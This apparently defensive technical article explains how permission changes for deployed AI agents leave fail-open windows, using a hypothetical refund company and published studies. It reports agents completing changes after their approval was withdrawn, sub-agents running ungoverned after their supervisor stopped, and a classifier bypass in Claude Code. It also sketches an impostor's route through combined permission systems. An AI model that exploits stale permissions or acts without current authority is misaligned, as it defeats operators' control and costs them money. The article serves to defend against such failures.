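# Fail-open transitional states when tightening permissions on deployed AI agents

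## How an AI agent's permissions are checked, and what failing open means

An AI agent is software, typically built around a language model, that carries out tasks for people. It acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a function outside the model, such as sending an e-mail or issuing a refund. Organisations that deploy agents set rules about which tool calls may run, and sometimes tighten them. A stricter rule often does not take effect everywhere at once. An agent that started work before the change may still have its old permissions, or the component that should refuse its calls may be down. A *fail-open window* is a period in which agents can still do what the intended stricter rule forbids.

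A hypothetical company has 200 AI customer-support agents. Each agent makes 30 tool calls an hour, and 2% of those calls are refunds of between $100 and $500. An agent may refund up to $500 without approval. The company then lowers that limit to $100.

### The path of a refund

A customer complains about a broken coffee machine, and the agent decides to refund $450. So far the model has produced only structured text that names the refund tool and the amount. Software around the model passes that text to an *enforcement point*, which checks whether the call may run and then runs or blocks it. In Oathpost, a system that Shaw (2026) tested under deliberately injected faults in *No Decision Without a Record*, the enforcement point is a client library wrapped around each tool. A gateway or a network proxy can do the same job. According to Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, the Model Context Protocol,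 a common interface between agents and tools, has no built-in point for evaluating a policy before a call runs, so somebody has to add one.

The enforcement point sends the proposed call to the *permission service*, the component that decides whether a tool call may run (called a "policy decision point" in the technical literature). Oathpost's permission service follows a fixed sequence. It first checks that it has the same policy version as the separate policy engine it consults. It then reads counters, such as how often the agent has repeated a call, looks the tool up in a register, and evaluates the policy in two engines that must agree on every rule. Next, it checks delegated authority, emergency stops and human approvals. It writes the decision to a tamper-evident log before returning one of three answers: allow, deny, or ask a human first. If the answer is allow, the enforcement point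 runs the refund tool, which instructs the payment system.

The rule can be short. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide to the policy language that Amazon's cloud division uses for agents, gives an example that permits a user called John to call a refund tool when the amount is below $500. The engine denies anything that no rule permits. The guide describes the limit as "$500 or less", but its code denies a refund of exactly $500, so an enforced rule can differ from the intended one even without a delay. Lowering the limit means changing one number. Stating the new limit in the agents' instructions would not be a substitute. AWS recommends a deterministic check outside the model, before the tool runs, because adversarial phrasing can defeat an instruction in a prompt.

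Changing the limit in the policy can leave the old limit in force elsewhere on the path. The refund tool presents a credential to the payment system, and that credential may have its own limit. If nothing else on the path checks the amount, an agent whose token was issued yesterday with authority for $500 keeps that authority until the token expires or someone revokes it. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, the user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain, and the virtual machine that runs the agent's code gets a narrower token for each session, which the operator can revoke separately, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

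An enforcement point that reuses an earlier decision to save time can have the same effect. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a control layer for agents, permits reuse only when the action, the policy and the state of the system are all unchanged, so a stored decision can't be used once the policy changes. The permission service's own copy of the policy can also be out of date. Oathpost's version check stops a decision when the service and its policy engine hold different versions, but the check passes if both hold the same outdated version. In each of these places, the company can end up with a *stale permission*, one that still works after the company has withdrawn the rule that granted it.

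### Failing open and failing closed

Now suppose the permission service has crashed, so the enforcement point gets no decision on a request for $450. *Failing open* means letting a call run when no valid permission decision is available, and *failing closed* means blocking it.

Oathpost's customers choose an open or closed setting for each role, the identity under which an agent acts. The setting applies when the client library cannot get a decision on a call. Under the closed setting, the library refuses the call. Under the open setting, which is the default, it records on local disk that the call ran without a decision, then lets it run. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026), a study of the same kind of system, points out that a role under full enforcement in normal operation still fails open in an outage unless someone has changed the setting. *Faramesh* describes the opposite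 default, under which a crash, a timeout or a broken connection leads to denial.

Failing open is usually compared to a door lock that unlocks when the power goes out, but the building trade confusingly calls this type of lock "fail safe". A "fail secure" lock stays locked, as iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022) explains. Fail secure is much more common on doors that only control who comes in, because otherwise a power cut would open the building to anyone, and people inside can still leave by the handle. Where the lock could also stop people from getting out, building codes typically require hardware that unlocks in a fire alarm or a power failure. "Safe" here refers to people and property, and a system that fails safe may still suffer a security compromise, according to the glossary entry *fail safe* from NIST, the US standards institute.

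Computer security has used nearly the same words for the reverse. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed "fail-safe defaults" among eight design principles, meaning that access is denied by default. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier. They argued that a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to fail by refusing it, which people notice quickly, while a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to fail by letting them in, which may never be noticed in ordinary use (page reproduced for a university security course in Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017).

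A policy engine's safe default applies only when the enforcement point can reach the engine. Amazon's policy engine denies any call that no rule permits, but an enforcement point that fails open would still run the $450 refund if it could not contact the engine. Whether it should fail open depends largely on the value of the calls that would otherwise be blocked.

### Late tightening and late loosening

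Suppose the company had instead raised the limit from $100 to $500, and the change reached the agents 45 minutes late. During that time, the agents would refuse refunds that the company now wanted to give. Customers would complain, and staff would soon find out. The agents could issue the refunds once the new rule arrived.

When the company lowers the limit and the change arrives late, the agents issue refunds above the new limit. The customers are pleased, and every log entry looks like a normal, approved refund. The company has lost the money or has to ask for it back. Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about design faults, but their point about which failures people notice also applies to timing.

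*Zanzibar*, by Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, describes the permission system behind Google services such as Drive and YouTube, which is designed to prevent a closely related problem called the "new enemy" problem. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add new material to the document. If a server checks Bob's access against the list as it stood before the removal, Bob can read material that was added after he lost access. To prevent this, Zanzibar stores a time-stamped token with each version of the document, and any later check must use permission data at least as fresh as the token. Checking against the latest data every time would also work, but it would need slow round trips between data centres around the world. The designers therefore knowingly accept some staleness in exchange for speed, and use the token to limit it where it would do damage.

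### Delay, exception and outage

A fail-open window can come from delay, a deliberate exception or an outage. Delay is the simplest cause, and it can open a window without anyone choosing to or anything breaking down. If the company publishes the $100 limit at noon but one of the servers that run the permission service doesn't load it until 12:45, agents that reach that server in the meantime work under the old limit.

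A deliberate exception is a decision to let the old authority continue. The company might let agents in the middle of a conversation finish under the $500 limit. Or it could put the new rule in *observe mode*, a setting in which the permission service evaluates and logs a rule but blocks nothing. Oathpost's log then shows "deny" as the decision and "allow" as the effective decision, and the refund goes out. Exceptions need an end date because, as Microsoft warns in its advice on agent permissions, temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. Distributing policies faster would fix the delay, but it would not end an exception that a manager has approved and forgotten.

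If the permission service crashes, client libraries set to fail open let calls through until it returns. Such an outage can allow actions that both the old and new rules forbid. During a delay or an exception, the old $500 limit still holds, but during an outage no permission decisions are made, so an agent could refund $2,000 unless the payment system rejects it.

### What is particular to agents

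Ordinary software has stale permissions too. What agents change is how long such permissions stay in use and how often something exercises them.

An agent's *session*, one continuous run with its credentials, context and unfinished work, can last much longer than a single request to a website. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, observe that a workflow can outlast the conditions under which somebody approved an action. Agents also choose their own route to a goal, so an administrator cannot easily list in advance which permissions a session will need. The common solution is to grant broad access for the whole task. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, compared two systems for handling such grants in controlled coding tasks. Both gave the agent the same permissions at the same moments, but only one withdrew each permission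 when the step that needed it was over. That system rejected all ten later attempts to reuse a permission, and the other allowed all ten. The test shows that leftover permissions can be reused, but it did not measure how often agents would try to reuse them in ordinary work.

Agents also hand work to other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes sub-agents that keep running, unseen and ungoverned, after someone terminates their supervisor agent. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example of a shutdown that looks complete but leaves work behind. The operator receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit, but a queue has already accepted a message from the agent, and a remote worker can still act on it. At the refund company, an agent could queue a $450 refund at 11:59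 and stop at noon, and a payment worker could still issue the refund at 12:10. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a fresh permission check at every privileged action, particularly after handoffs, delays and retries, and in this case the check has to happen when the worker issues the refund.

The company's 200 agents make a total of 6,000 tool calls an hour, or about 1.7 a second. Software can easily check that many. Oathpost's permission service, running on one laptop, sustained a median of 58.5 decisions a second for a single customer. No realistic team of supervisors could read 6,000 calls an hour, and usually nobody tries. Asking a person to approve each call is of limited help. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them.

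Retries add risk when no person is watching them. A retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown, as Zhou and Zhang note, so one intended refund may become two. A retry can also reach a different server, so a refund refused under the new limit may succeed on a server that still has the old one. Oathpost's client library retries a request at most twice, and only after a failed connection or certain error responses. It attaches the same identifier to each retry so that a repeated request gets the stored answer. Those limits apply only to the library's own retries, so the model can still respond to a refusal by proposing the refund again as a new call.

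### The size of a window

A simple product gives the number of forbidden calls that a window lets through:

**exposure = agents × calls per hour × share of calls newly forbidden × hours open**

For the refund company, 200 × 30 × 0.02 = 120 newly forbidden refunds an hour. If the old limit stays in force for 45 minutes (0.75 hours), the exposure is 90 refunds, with a total face value between $9,000 and $45,000.

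This assumes that all 200 agents work under the old limit for the full 45 minutes. If the new limit reaches them at a steady pace during that time, the average agent is exposed for half as long and the count falls to 45. For an outage, the share must be larger than 2%, because refunds above $500, which the old rule would have stopped, can also go through.

The estimate of ninety refunds counts opportunities for harm, and the actual harm may be much smaller or larger. A supervisor might have approved most of those refunds anyway, but a customer who learned of the window could use it for fraud. Afterwards the company can replace the estimate with a count from its logs, though a logged "allow" proves only that the permission service reached a decision, not that the refund went out. The decision may have reached the client too late, as 4,548 decisions (3.6% of the total) did in Shaw's fault tests,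 where the client had a two-second deadline.

The formula also assumes that agents behave the same way during the window as they did before it. The 2% was measured when a $450 refund was routine. If some agents start being refused, they may try again, look for another tool, or split the $450 into five refunds of $90, and the 2% would then be the wrong number to multiply by.

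## Sessions and credentials that keep old permissions after the rule changes

The last factor in the exposure formula, the hours a window stays open, depends on where the old permission is stored and how long each copy lasts. At the refund company, the $500 limit could remain in the agents' credentials, in stored copies of the policy or of earlier decisions, and in the text the model reads.

### Credentials that contain the permission

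An access token is a signed statement of what its holder may do until a set expiry time. The issuer checks the current rules only once, when it creates the token. After that, the payment system only has to verify the signature and expiry time, which it can do without contacting the issuer. This is fast and lets work continue while the issuer is down, but the payment system can't tell if the company has since lowered the limit. If tokens last an hour, an agent that obtained one with a $500 limit at 11:59 can use it until 12:59, even if the company lowers the limit at noon.

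Tokens in Entra, Microsoft's identity service, last an hour by default, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*. Entra can recheck the rules each time a token is renewed. Microsoft tried making tokens expire sooner, but found that this made services less reliable and worse to use "without eliminating risks".

A token that only identifies the agent doesn't have this problem, because the permission service has to look up the limit somewhere else, though that lookup has its own delays.

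### Policy copies and cached decisions

A permission service keeps copies of a policy on its servers, and the copies don't all update at once. In Google Cloud, according to *Access change propagation*, a policy edit typically takes effect in 2 minutes but can take 7 minutes or longer. Changes to group membership typically take several minutes and can take hours. In the meantime, people and programs may still be able to use a role that an administrator has revoked.

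Google Cloud also notes that removing a member from a group generally takes longer to propagate than adding one. If the group grants access, revoking access is therefore slower than granting it. A company could instead write a deny rule for a group and add agents to that group to restrict them, though editing the policy directly would usually be faster than either group change.

An enforcement point adds further delay if it stores decisions. When it keeps each "allow" for five minutes, one made at 12:01 from an old policy copy still works at 12:05, even if the copy updated at 12:02. Google's Zanzibar, described by Pang and colleagues, also stores results, but it labels each one with the time of the permission data behind it and reuses it only for checks that use data from that same time. It rounds these times to one or ten seconds so that many requests can share a result.

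### Rules that exist only in the agent's context

An agent's context is the text the model reads before each step, such as the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. If the refund limit exists only there, it has no expiry time. A session that began at 11:50 with an instruction to refund up to $500 keeps that instruction until someone replaces it or the session ends. New sessions can have the same problem if they start from an old template. For example, some of Anthropic's sub-agents started under legacy instructions.

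The company could send every running session a message with the new limit, but the message may not stay in the context intact. Context size is limited, so the software around the model drops or summarises older text to make room. According to *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a rule can disappear, weaken or become attached to the wrong object before it reaches the model. For example, a rule against deleting release files until a verification step succeeds might be summarised as an instruction to clean up files when appropriate.

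To measure this, Santos-Grueiro replayed recorded histories from two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands, and varied the amount of other text relative to the available space. A rule in the protected system area always survived, but one stored as an ordinary early message often did not. With AutoGen's token-limited memory, a rule stored as a message survived in 15% of cases when the other text amounted to half the available space, and in none when it amounted to three quarters. OpenHands's summarising memory preserved the rule at three quarters but weakened it in every case once the other text equalled the available space.

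The experiment doesn't show that this happens often. In the original recordings, the other text never took up more than 11.3% of the space. None of the five models proposed a forbidden action in 90 runs, even in the 20 where truncation had removed or damaged the rule. However, the tool descriptions in all 90 runs still contained indirect hints about the policy, which may have helped. An agent using a refund tool that still accepts $500 would have no such hint that the limit is now $100.

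Repeating the current rules before every step helps only if they all fit in the available space. In a separate test with too little space, a system that repeated the rules as best it could ran the model with some of them missing in 25 of 48 cases. When Santos-Grueiro added a check that the full set fitted, the system stopped in those 25 cases instead. Enforcing the limit outside the model is more reliable. An outdated prompt then leads to refused calls, which waste time but don't lose money.

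### The worst case for the refund company

Suppose the refund company's token issuer works from a policy copy that updates after 2 minutes. It writes the refund limit into tokens that last 60 minutes, and the enforcement point stores decisions for 5 minutes. The delays can then line up as follows:

1. At 12:00 the company publishes the $100 limit.
2. Just before 12:02 the issuer, still working from the old copy, issues a token with a $500 limit. It expires just before 13:02.
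3. Moments before the token expires, the enforcement point accepts it for a $450 refund and stores "allow" for five minutes.
4. Just before 13:07 the stored decision expires, and the agent's next $450 refund fails.

The window lasts 2 + 60 + 5 = 67 minutes. At 120 newly forbidden refunds an hour, that makes 120 × 67/60 = 134 refunds, with a total face value between $13,400 and $67,000.

The count reaches 134 only if all 200 agents renew their tokens at the worst moment. If renewals are spread evenly over the hour, the average token has 30 minutes left at 12:02, so the average window is about 32 minutes and the company should expect about 64 refunds to get through. Stored decisions barely affect this average. Each agent makes a refund of this size only about once every 100 minutes, so it will rarely have a stored decision when its token expires. The company still can't rely on the new limit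 until 67 minutes have passed.

The delays add up because each step trusts the result of the previous one without looking at the policy again. Different design changes remove different parts of the sum:

| Design change | Worst case | Newly forbidden refunds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67 minutes | 134 |
| The issuer reads the latest policy before issuing a token | 65 minutes | 130 |
| A stored decision expires no later than the token behind it | 62 minutes | 124 |
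| Tokens last 5 minutes | 12 minutes | 24 |
| Tokens only identify the agent, and the permission service applies the limit from its policy copy | 7 minutes | 14 |
| The payment system checks the latest policy as it issues each refund | 0 minutes | 0 |

Removing the limit from the token helps far more than fixing either of the other delays. Tying stored decisions to a policy version, as the Faramesh control layer does, would not shorten the 67 minutes, because the stored decision in step 3 took the old limit from the token. When that decision was made, at about 13:02, the policy copy had already been up to date for an hour.

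### Revoking a token before it expires

A company that keeps the limit in its tokens can still revoke them before they expire. The payment system could check every token it receives with the issuer, which is called introspection. Another option is continuous access evaluation, in which the issuer and the services that accept its tokens notify each other of security-relevant changes as they happen (Insinuator, *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID*, 2026). Microsoft made its version generally available in January 2022.

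When an administrator revokes a user's access, Entra sends an event to services such as Exchange. The service then rejects the user's token the next time the user's software presents it, even though the token hasn't expired. The rejection includes a challenge that signals the software to discard its stored token and go back to Entra, which rechecks all the conditions. Microsoft aims for a near-immediate response but warns that it can take up to 15 minutes.

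In exchange, tokens can last up to 28 hours. Microsoft argues that the longer lifetime makes applications more stable without weakening security, because events now end access when necessary. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes "aren't necessarily good", since Microsoft's argument depends on what the applications support. If the refund company used 28-hour tokens and its payment system never received the revocation, the tokens alone could allow 28 × 120 = 3,360 refunds.

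Lowering a refund limit also doesn't trigger a fast response. Microsoft's list of critical events covers deleted or disabled accounts, password changes, newly enabled multifactor authentication, explicit revocation and high user risk. Changes to access policies and group membership can take up to a day to apply, although Microsoft has reduced the delay to two hours for some policy updates. It advises administrators to revoke the user's session if such a change must apply immediately.

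Coverage is narrower for software that acts under its own identity, as many agents do. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the feature works only for requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's main data interface. It can enforce access policies based on location and risk, and it revokes tokens when an administrator disables or deletes the identity or Entra rates the identity as high risk. It does not cover "managed identities", whose credentials Microsoft manages for the customer. The application must also declare that it can handle a challenge. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) confirmed that Microsoft's command-line tool does this, but left open whether other vendors would follow.

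The open standard behind these systems could handle the refund limit better. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines one event for a revoked session and another for a changed claim, which is a single statement inside a token. An issuer could use the second event to announce that a token's limit is now $100, and the agent could continue its conversation. The standard covers "robotic users" as well as human ones. It defines the message, but the payment system's developers would still have to write the code that acts on it.

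### Changes that arrive in the wrong order

Revoking tokens before the issuer has the new policy can let agents regain their old permissions. Suppose the company publishes the new limit and revokes every token at 12:00. At 12:01 an agent returns to the issuer, whose policy copy is still old, and receives a new $500 token that lasts until 13:01. The log shows a successful revocation, but the agent still has its old permission. The company has to delay revocation until the issuer's copy has updated, or prevent the issuer from granting tokens based on a copy older than the change.

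Zanzibar's "new enemy" problem, in which a user can see material added after he lost access, arises from the same kind of mistake. In an example from Pang and colleagues, Alice removes Bob from a folder's access list and then asks Charlie to move new documents into the folder, where they inherit its list. If a server checks access using data that includes the move but not the earlier removal, it relies on a state that never existed, and Bob can read the new documents.

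Google prevents this by storing access lists in a database that gives every change a timestamp consistent with cause and effect. A check that reflects Charlie's move must then also reflect Alice's removal. The refund company could do something similar by attaching the new policy's version number to the revocation and having the issuer wait until its copy of the policy reaches that version.

Zanzibar runs most permission checks against slightly old data, but it uses the latest data when a user is about to save a change to a document. Using the latest data also makes sense for refunds, since they are changes too and are harder to reverse than most edits.

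### Checking permission at the moment of the refund

Even when the system checks the latest policy, some time passes between the check and the refund. The company might lower the limit during that time, or the agent's request might differ from the one somebody approved. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about problems of this kind, all since fixed, in three agent products. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and two each concern the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code.

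In 12 of the 17, nothing had changed since the approval, but the approval did not cover what the agent did. Cursor, for example, showed the user a command without some of its arguments. Claude Code accepted a plugin pinned to one version but could then install the latest code from a branch with the same name.

In the other five, the approval stayed valid after the facts behind it changed. OpenClaw could run a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it. In another OpenClaw advisory, which closely matches the refund company's situation, the product queued an approved action, the operator tightened the policy, and the action ran anyway. The fix checks the policy when OpenClaw delivers the queued action to the machine that will run it, which still leaves a short gap before the action runs.

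Santos-Grueiro proposes making the check part of the action itself. The component that makes the change permanent, here the payment system, must find one complete and current justification in the same indivisible step as the refund. Formally, with *C* as the set of justifications that accompany the request:

**a refund may go ahead ⇔ some single justification *J* in *C* meets every condition at that moment**

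The conditions are that the approval is still in effect, the facts it relied on still hold, any earlier steps have finished, the request exactly matches the approved one, and nobody has cancelled the route the request came through.

Checking separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version can allow an action that no single approval justifies. Suppose one supervisor approves a $450 refund for version 7 of an order, and the customer then changes the order, creating version 8. Another supervisor approves the refund for version 8 but then withdraws the approval. The first approval passes one check and the second passes the other, although no live approval covers the current order. Santos-Grueiro's computer-checked proof shows that requiring one complete justification prevents this, given honest approval records. The mix-up occurred only in constructed test cases, not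 in the advisories.

The approval service and the payment system are often separate, and neither can check the other's records in one step, so the approval service issues a reservation. This is a short-lived permit that works only once and only for one specific refund. The payment system uses up the permit as it issues the refund.

### What agents did when an approval disappeared

Santos-Grueiro tested whether capable agents notice a withdrawn approval by themselves, using five models on 18 tasks that involved lasting changes to local services. The instructions allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the test withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status.

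The table gives the number of runs in which the agent finished the task with an unauthorised change. Each cell covers 36 runs, except those for Claude Fable 5, whose provider refused some requests as possible cyber misuse.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
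| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

A notice worked well for the three strongest models. Qwen's 15 failures were partly due to timing. In 12 of them, it sent the final request together with the preparatory one, before any notice could arrive. The status tool most helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs. Sonnet checked in only 12 and improved much less. For the refund company, these results suggest telling running agents about the new limit instead of relying on them to check.

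The agent could not detect some of the changes made without a signal, so those failures are weak evidence about its judgment. But 14 of the 36 were visible through the ordinary tools for reading records, and of those 14, GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead without authority in 8 cases and Sonnet in 9.

A notice also can't help when the model gets no turn to read it. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, pauses for human approval and then runs the approved call without rechecking the situation. In tests where the facts changed during the pause, all 28 pending changes went through without valid authority. In matching runs, an added check at the moment of execution stopped all 28.

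Ordinary performance tests may not reveal the problem either. Santos-Grueiro took three tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark that includes retail customer service, and withdrew the customer's permission just before the agent's first change. Gemma, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet still made the change in all 12 runs. The benchmark's scorer gave every run full marks because it checked only the final state of the database.

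Blocking the change didn't necessarily stop useful work. In a coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet fixed bugs and then tried to publish the result after losing approval. All 12 attempts reached the live version when approval wasn't checked at publication, compared with none when it was. In 11 of the 12 runs with the check, the agent published to a separately approved test area instead. The instructions had named that fallback, so the result shows that agents can follow an alternative they are given.

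The guarantee holds only if the approval records are trustworthy, the policy lists every relevant fact, and no refund can bypass the payment system. A reservation also remains valid after the company withdraws the approval behind it, which recreates a stale permission for a very short time. In one test, a reservation issued at clock tick 10 still worked at tick 12, although the approval had ended at tick 11. In cloud tests on separate records, reservations that lasted 300 milliseconds allowed at least 99.69% of requests to finish in every repetition. At 120 refunds an hour, the company would expect about 0.01 refunds to hold a valid reservation of that length when it lowered the limit. The advisories show that products have had such faults, but not how common they are.

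### Repairing an approval after part of it changes

Revoking all of an agent's permissions whenever one rule changes is safe but wasteful. Lowering the refund limit, for example, doesn't affect an agent's permission to look up an order. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related case, in which a user changes part of an instruction during a task. Its system records each approval, each verified fact and each conclusion that depends on them. When one of these changes, the system invalidates only that item and whatever depends on it.

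In their example, a user booking flights for two passengers moves passenger B to another day. The system discards B's chosen flight but keeps the approvals for passenger A. If B's new fare is $120 and the user had set a maximum of $100, the system asks only whether to raise B's maximum. It then checks the booking again just before making it. Users can revise limits they set themselves, but their consent can't override a business rule. The refund company's limit is a business rule, so no customer could get the system to restore $500.

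Wang and colleagues tested the system with three models on airline and retail tasks. The number of tasks with an unsafe change fell from 75 to 8, and task success stayed the same or improved in five of the six combinations of model and domain. They also compared ways of treating earlier approvals, using fixed rules in place of live models. Reusing approvals without checking whether anything had changed led to unsafe actions in 702 cases. Discarding them all and asking again led to none, but when the system could get only four answers, it completed 25% of cases. Selective repair completed 91.7%, also without an unsafe action.

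The results depend on developers correctly declaring what each approval relies on. If nobody has recorded that a queued refund's approval relies on the refund limit, the approval will remain valid after the limit is lowered. The users were also simulated, and real users might approve requests less carefully.

### Fresh checks or short-lived credentials

In general, tokens reduce the load on the permission service only if they last longer than the typical gap between an agent's calls. The refund company's 200 agents make 6,000 tool calls an hour, an average of one per agent every two minutes. They would renew 60-minute tokens 200 times an hour, 5-minute tokens 2,400 times, and 2-minute tokens 6,000 times. Instead of using 2-minute tokens, the company could check permissions on every call with the same number of requests, and no agent would act on permissions that were up to two minutes out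 of date.

Fresh checks take little time compared with the seconds a model often needs to produce a call. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the complete path from request to committed change typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Choosing a complete justification took only 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a simpler check would have. Contention was a bigger problem. When 16 requests competed to change the same record, one succeeded and the other 15 failed, because the first change had made their approvals out of date. Refunds on different orders wouldn't normally collide this way.

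In a worldwide service, distance also slows checks that need recent data. Pang and colleagues found that checks at Google needing data less than 10 seconds old often had to travel to another region. About a hundred times as many checks could use older data, and half of those took no more than about 3 milliseconds even at the busiest times.

The main argument for tokens is that they keep working when the permission service is down. If every call needs a new permission check, an outage either stops all 200 agents or forces the company to let calls through unchecked. With hour-long tokens, most of the agents could keep working through a short outage, but agents could also keep using a withdrawn permission for up to an hour.

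The company could treat calls differently depending on the risk. It could use hour-long tokens to identify its agents and authorise routine work, and require a fresh check for each refund over $100. That would mean 120 fresh checks an hour, and an outage would hold up only those refunds.

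## Moving agents from one permission system to another

An old permission system keeps working until someone switches it off, unlike old tokens and stored decisions, which expire by themselves. A company replacing its permission system may run the old and new ones together for weeks. During that time, what agents can do depends on how the company combines the two systems' decisions.

Suppose the refund company buys a new permission system. It enforces the $100 limit and, for the first time, lets agents change the card a refund goes to for customers whose old card has expired.

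### Accepting either answer or requiring both

Let *O* be the set of tool calls that the old system allows and *N* the set that the new one allows. If the company runs a call when either system allows it, agents can make every call in the union, *O* ∪ *N*. If the company runs a call only when both systems allow it, agents can make only the calls in the intersection, *O* ∩ *N*.

| Tool call | Old system | New system | Either (union) | Both (intersection) |
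|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| Refund $80 | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| Refund $450 | allow | deny | allow | deny |
| Change the card a refund goes to | deny | allow | allow | deny |
| Delete a customer's account | deny | deny | deny | deny |

Each system alone allows three of these calls, and the union allows four, so an attacker can combine calls that neither system allows together. Suppose an impostor gets into a customer's account. Under the old system, the impostor can talk an agent into a $450 refund, but the money goes to the real customer's card. Under the new system, the impostor can redirect a refund, but only up to $100. While the company accepts any call that either system allows, the impostor can change the card and then collect $450.

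A union allows more than either system alone exactly when each system allows something the other forbids. If the company had only lowered the limit, *O* would contain all of *N*, and the union would equal *O*. The migration would then delay the tightening without allowing anything new. But new systems tend to include new features, so pure tightenings are probably less common.

Limits on the number of calls can also add up. Suppose each system allows an agent ten refunds a day, and the company checks the old system only when the new one denies a call. After the new system has approved ten refunds, the old one can still approve ten more, for a total of twenty. Comparing *O* and *N* call by call wouldn't reveal this, because both systems allow each refund on its own.

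*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives an even less intuitive example. An agent is allowed to delete objects A and B once each. The system searches its permissions in order, and the first covers one deletion of B, the second one deletion of A. The agent can therefore delete A and then B. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either object. Deleting A now uses up that permission, and the remaining one covers only A, so the change blocks the legitimate deletion of B and allows a forbidden second deletion of A.

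Their checker approved all 21 test revisions that kept existing workflows running and none of the 30 that broke one. They wrote all 51 revisions themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how often real revisions go wrong. The result also covers only whether old workflows keep running, while a migration must also avoid letting agents do more than intended. For example, when they raised the limit on how often an agent could send a report, every old workflow still ran, but the agent could now send the report twice.

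### Why teams accept either answer

Allowing a request if either the old or the new permission system permits it keeps existing work running. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on clusters of machines, risked interrupting such work when it replaced an older permission system with one based on roles. Older clusters often gave every service account, the identity under which a program runs, full access to the cluster's control interface, while the new system gave most of them almost no access by default. An immediate switch could have stopped programs that had never needed a role before.

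Kubernetes' official guide, *Using RBAC Authorization*, describes a transition in which both systems run and either can allow a request. Kubernetes (2017) recommended this approach but acknowledged that the more permissive system determines what is allowed, so administrators can't fully control permissions with the new one.

In the guide's set-up, the server checks each request against the role-based system first, and against the old system only if the first refuses. The opposite order would produce the same decisions, but the server would never check the requests that the old system allowed against the new one. With the guide's order and detailed logging, administrators can find each request that the new system refuses and grant the missing roles. They remove the old system once programs run without such refusals.

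That stopping rule isn't quite right for a deliberate tightening. The refund company's log would show 120 refused refunds an hour, and the company wants those refusals. An administrator who granted a permission for every logged refusal would restore the old permissions in the new system. A log with no new refusals can also mislead, since a quarterly job may not have run yet.

The guide also gives a command that reproduces the old system's broad permissions in one step by making every service account a cluster administrator, but warns against using it. If the company ran this command, it would have nominally finished its migration, and the new system's log would show no refusals.

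If either of two permission systems can approve a request, the lenient one can let through what the stricter one wouldn't. Kubernetes notes that combining role-based rules with a mode called AlwaysAllow has the same effect as AlwaysAllow alone, because role-based rules can grant a request but can't veto it. Vetoes prevent this problem if the combined check respects them. Anthropic says that a deny rule in Claude Code, its coding agent, blocks an action in every permission mode. With a similar rule, the refund company could accept an approval from either system for most calls and still forbid refunds over $100 from the first day.

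Claude Code goes through a small version of this migration when a session switches from Manual mode to auto mode. In Manual mode, it asks the user before most risky actions, and users can write rules that approve some of them in advance. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead. If every approval rule stayed active after the switch, a command could run when either a rule or the classifier approved it. Claude Code therefore suspends the broadest rules, such as one approving every shell command, when a session enters auto mode. Before version 2.1.236, it left rules for the Monitor tool active even though that tool also runs shell commands, so those commands could skip the classifier.

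### What requiring both answers breaks

The intersection is financially safer, but it may block work that people need. At the refund company, agents could look up orders and refund $80. An agent halfway through a $450 refund would have to stop, and a customer with an expired card still couldn't use the new feature. Both permission services would also have to be up. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, both work about 99.8% of the time, which roughly doubles the downtime.

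Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, propose a score that captures both kinds of failure. For each pair of a forbidden action and a required one, let *D* be 1 if the forbidden action ran and *A* be 1 if the required one did:

**selective correctness = (1 − D) × A**

Suppose the $450 refund is the forbidden action and the card change is the required one. The union allows both actions, so it scores (1 − 1) × 1 = 0. The intersection blocks both, so it scores (1 − 0) × 0 = 0. Only the new system alone scores 1. A company that counted only blocked refunds would rate the intersection as perfect. Similarly, in one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a reviewer that judged data only by its type withheld most forbidden values but never let the matching permitted value through.

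### Exceptions with an owner and an end date

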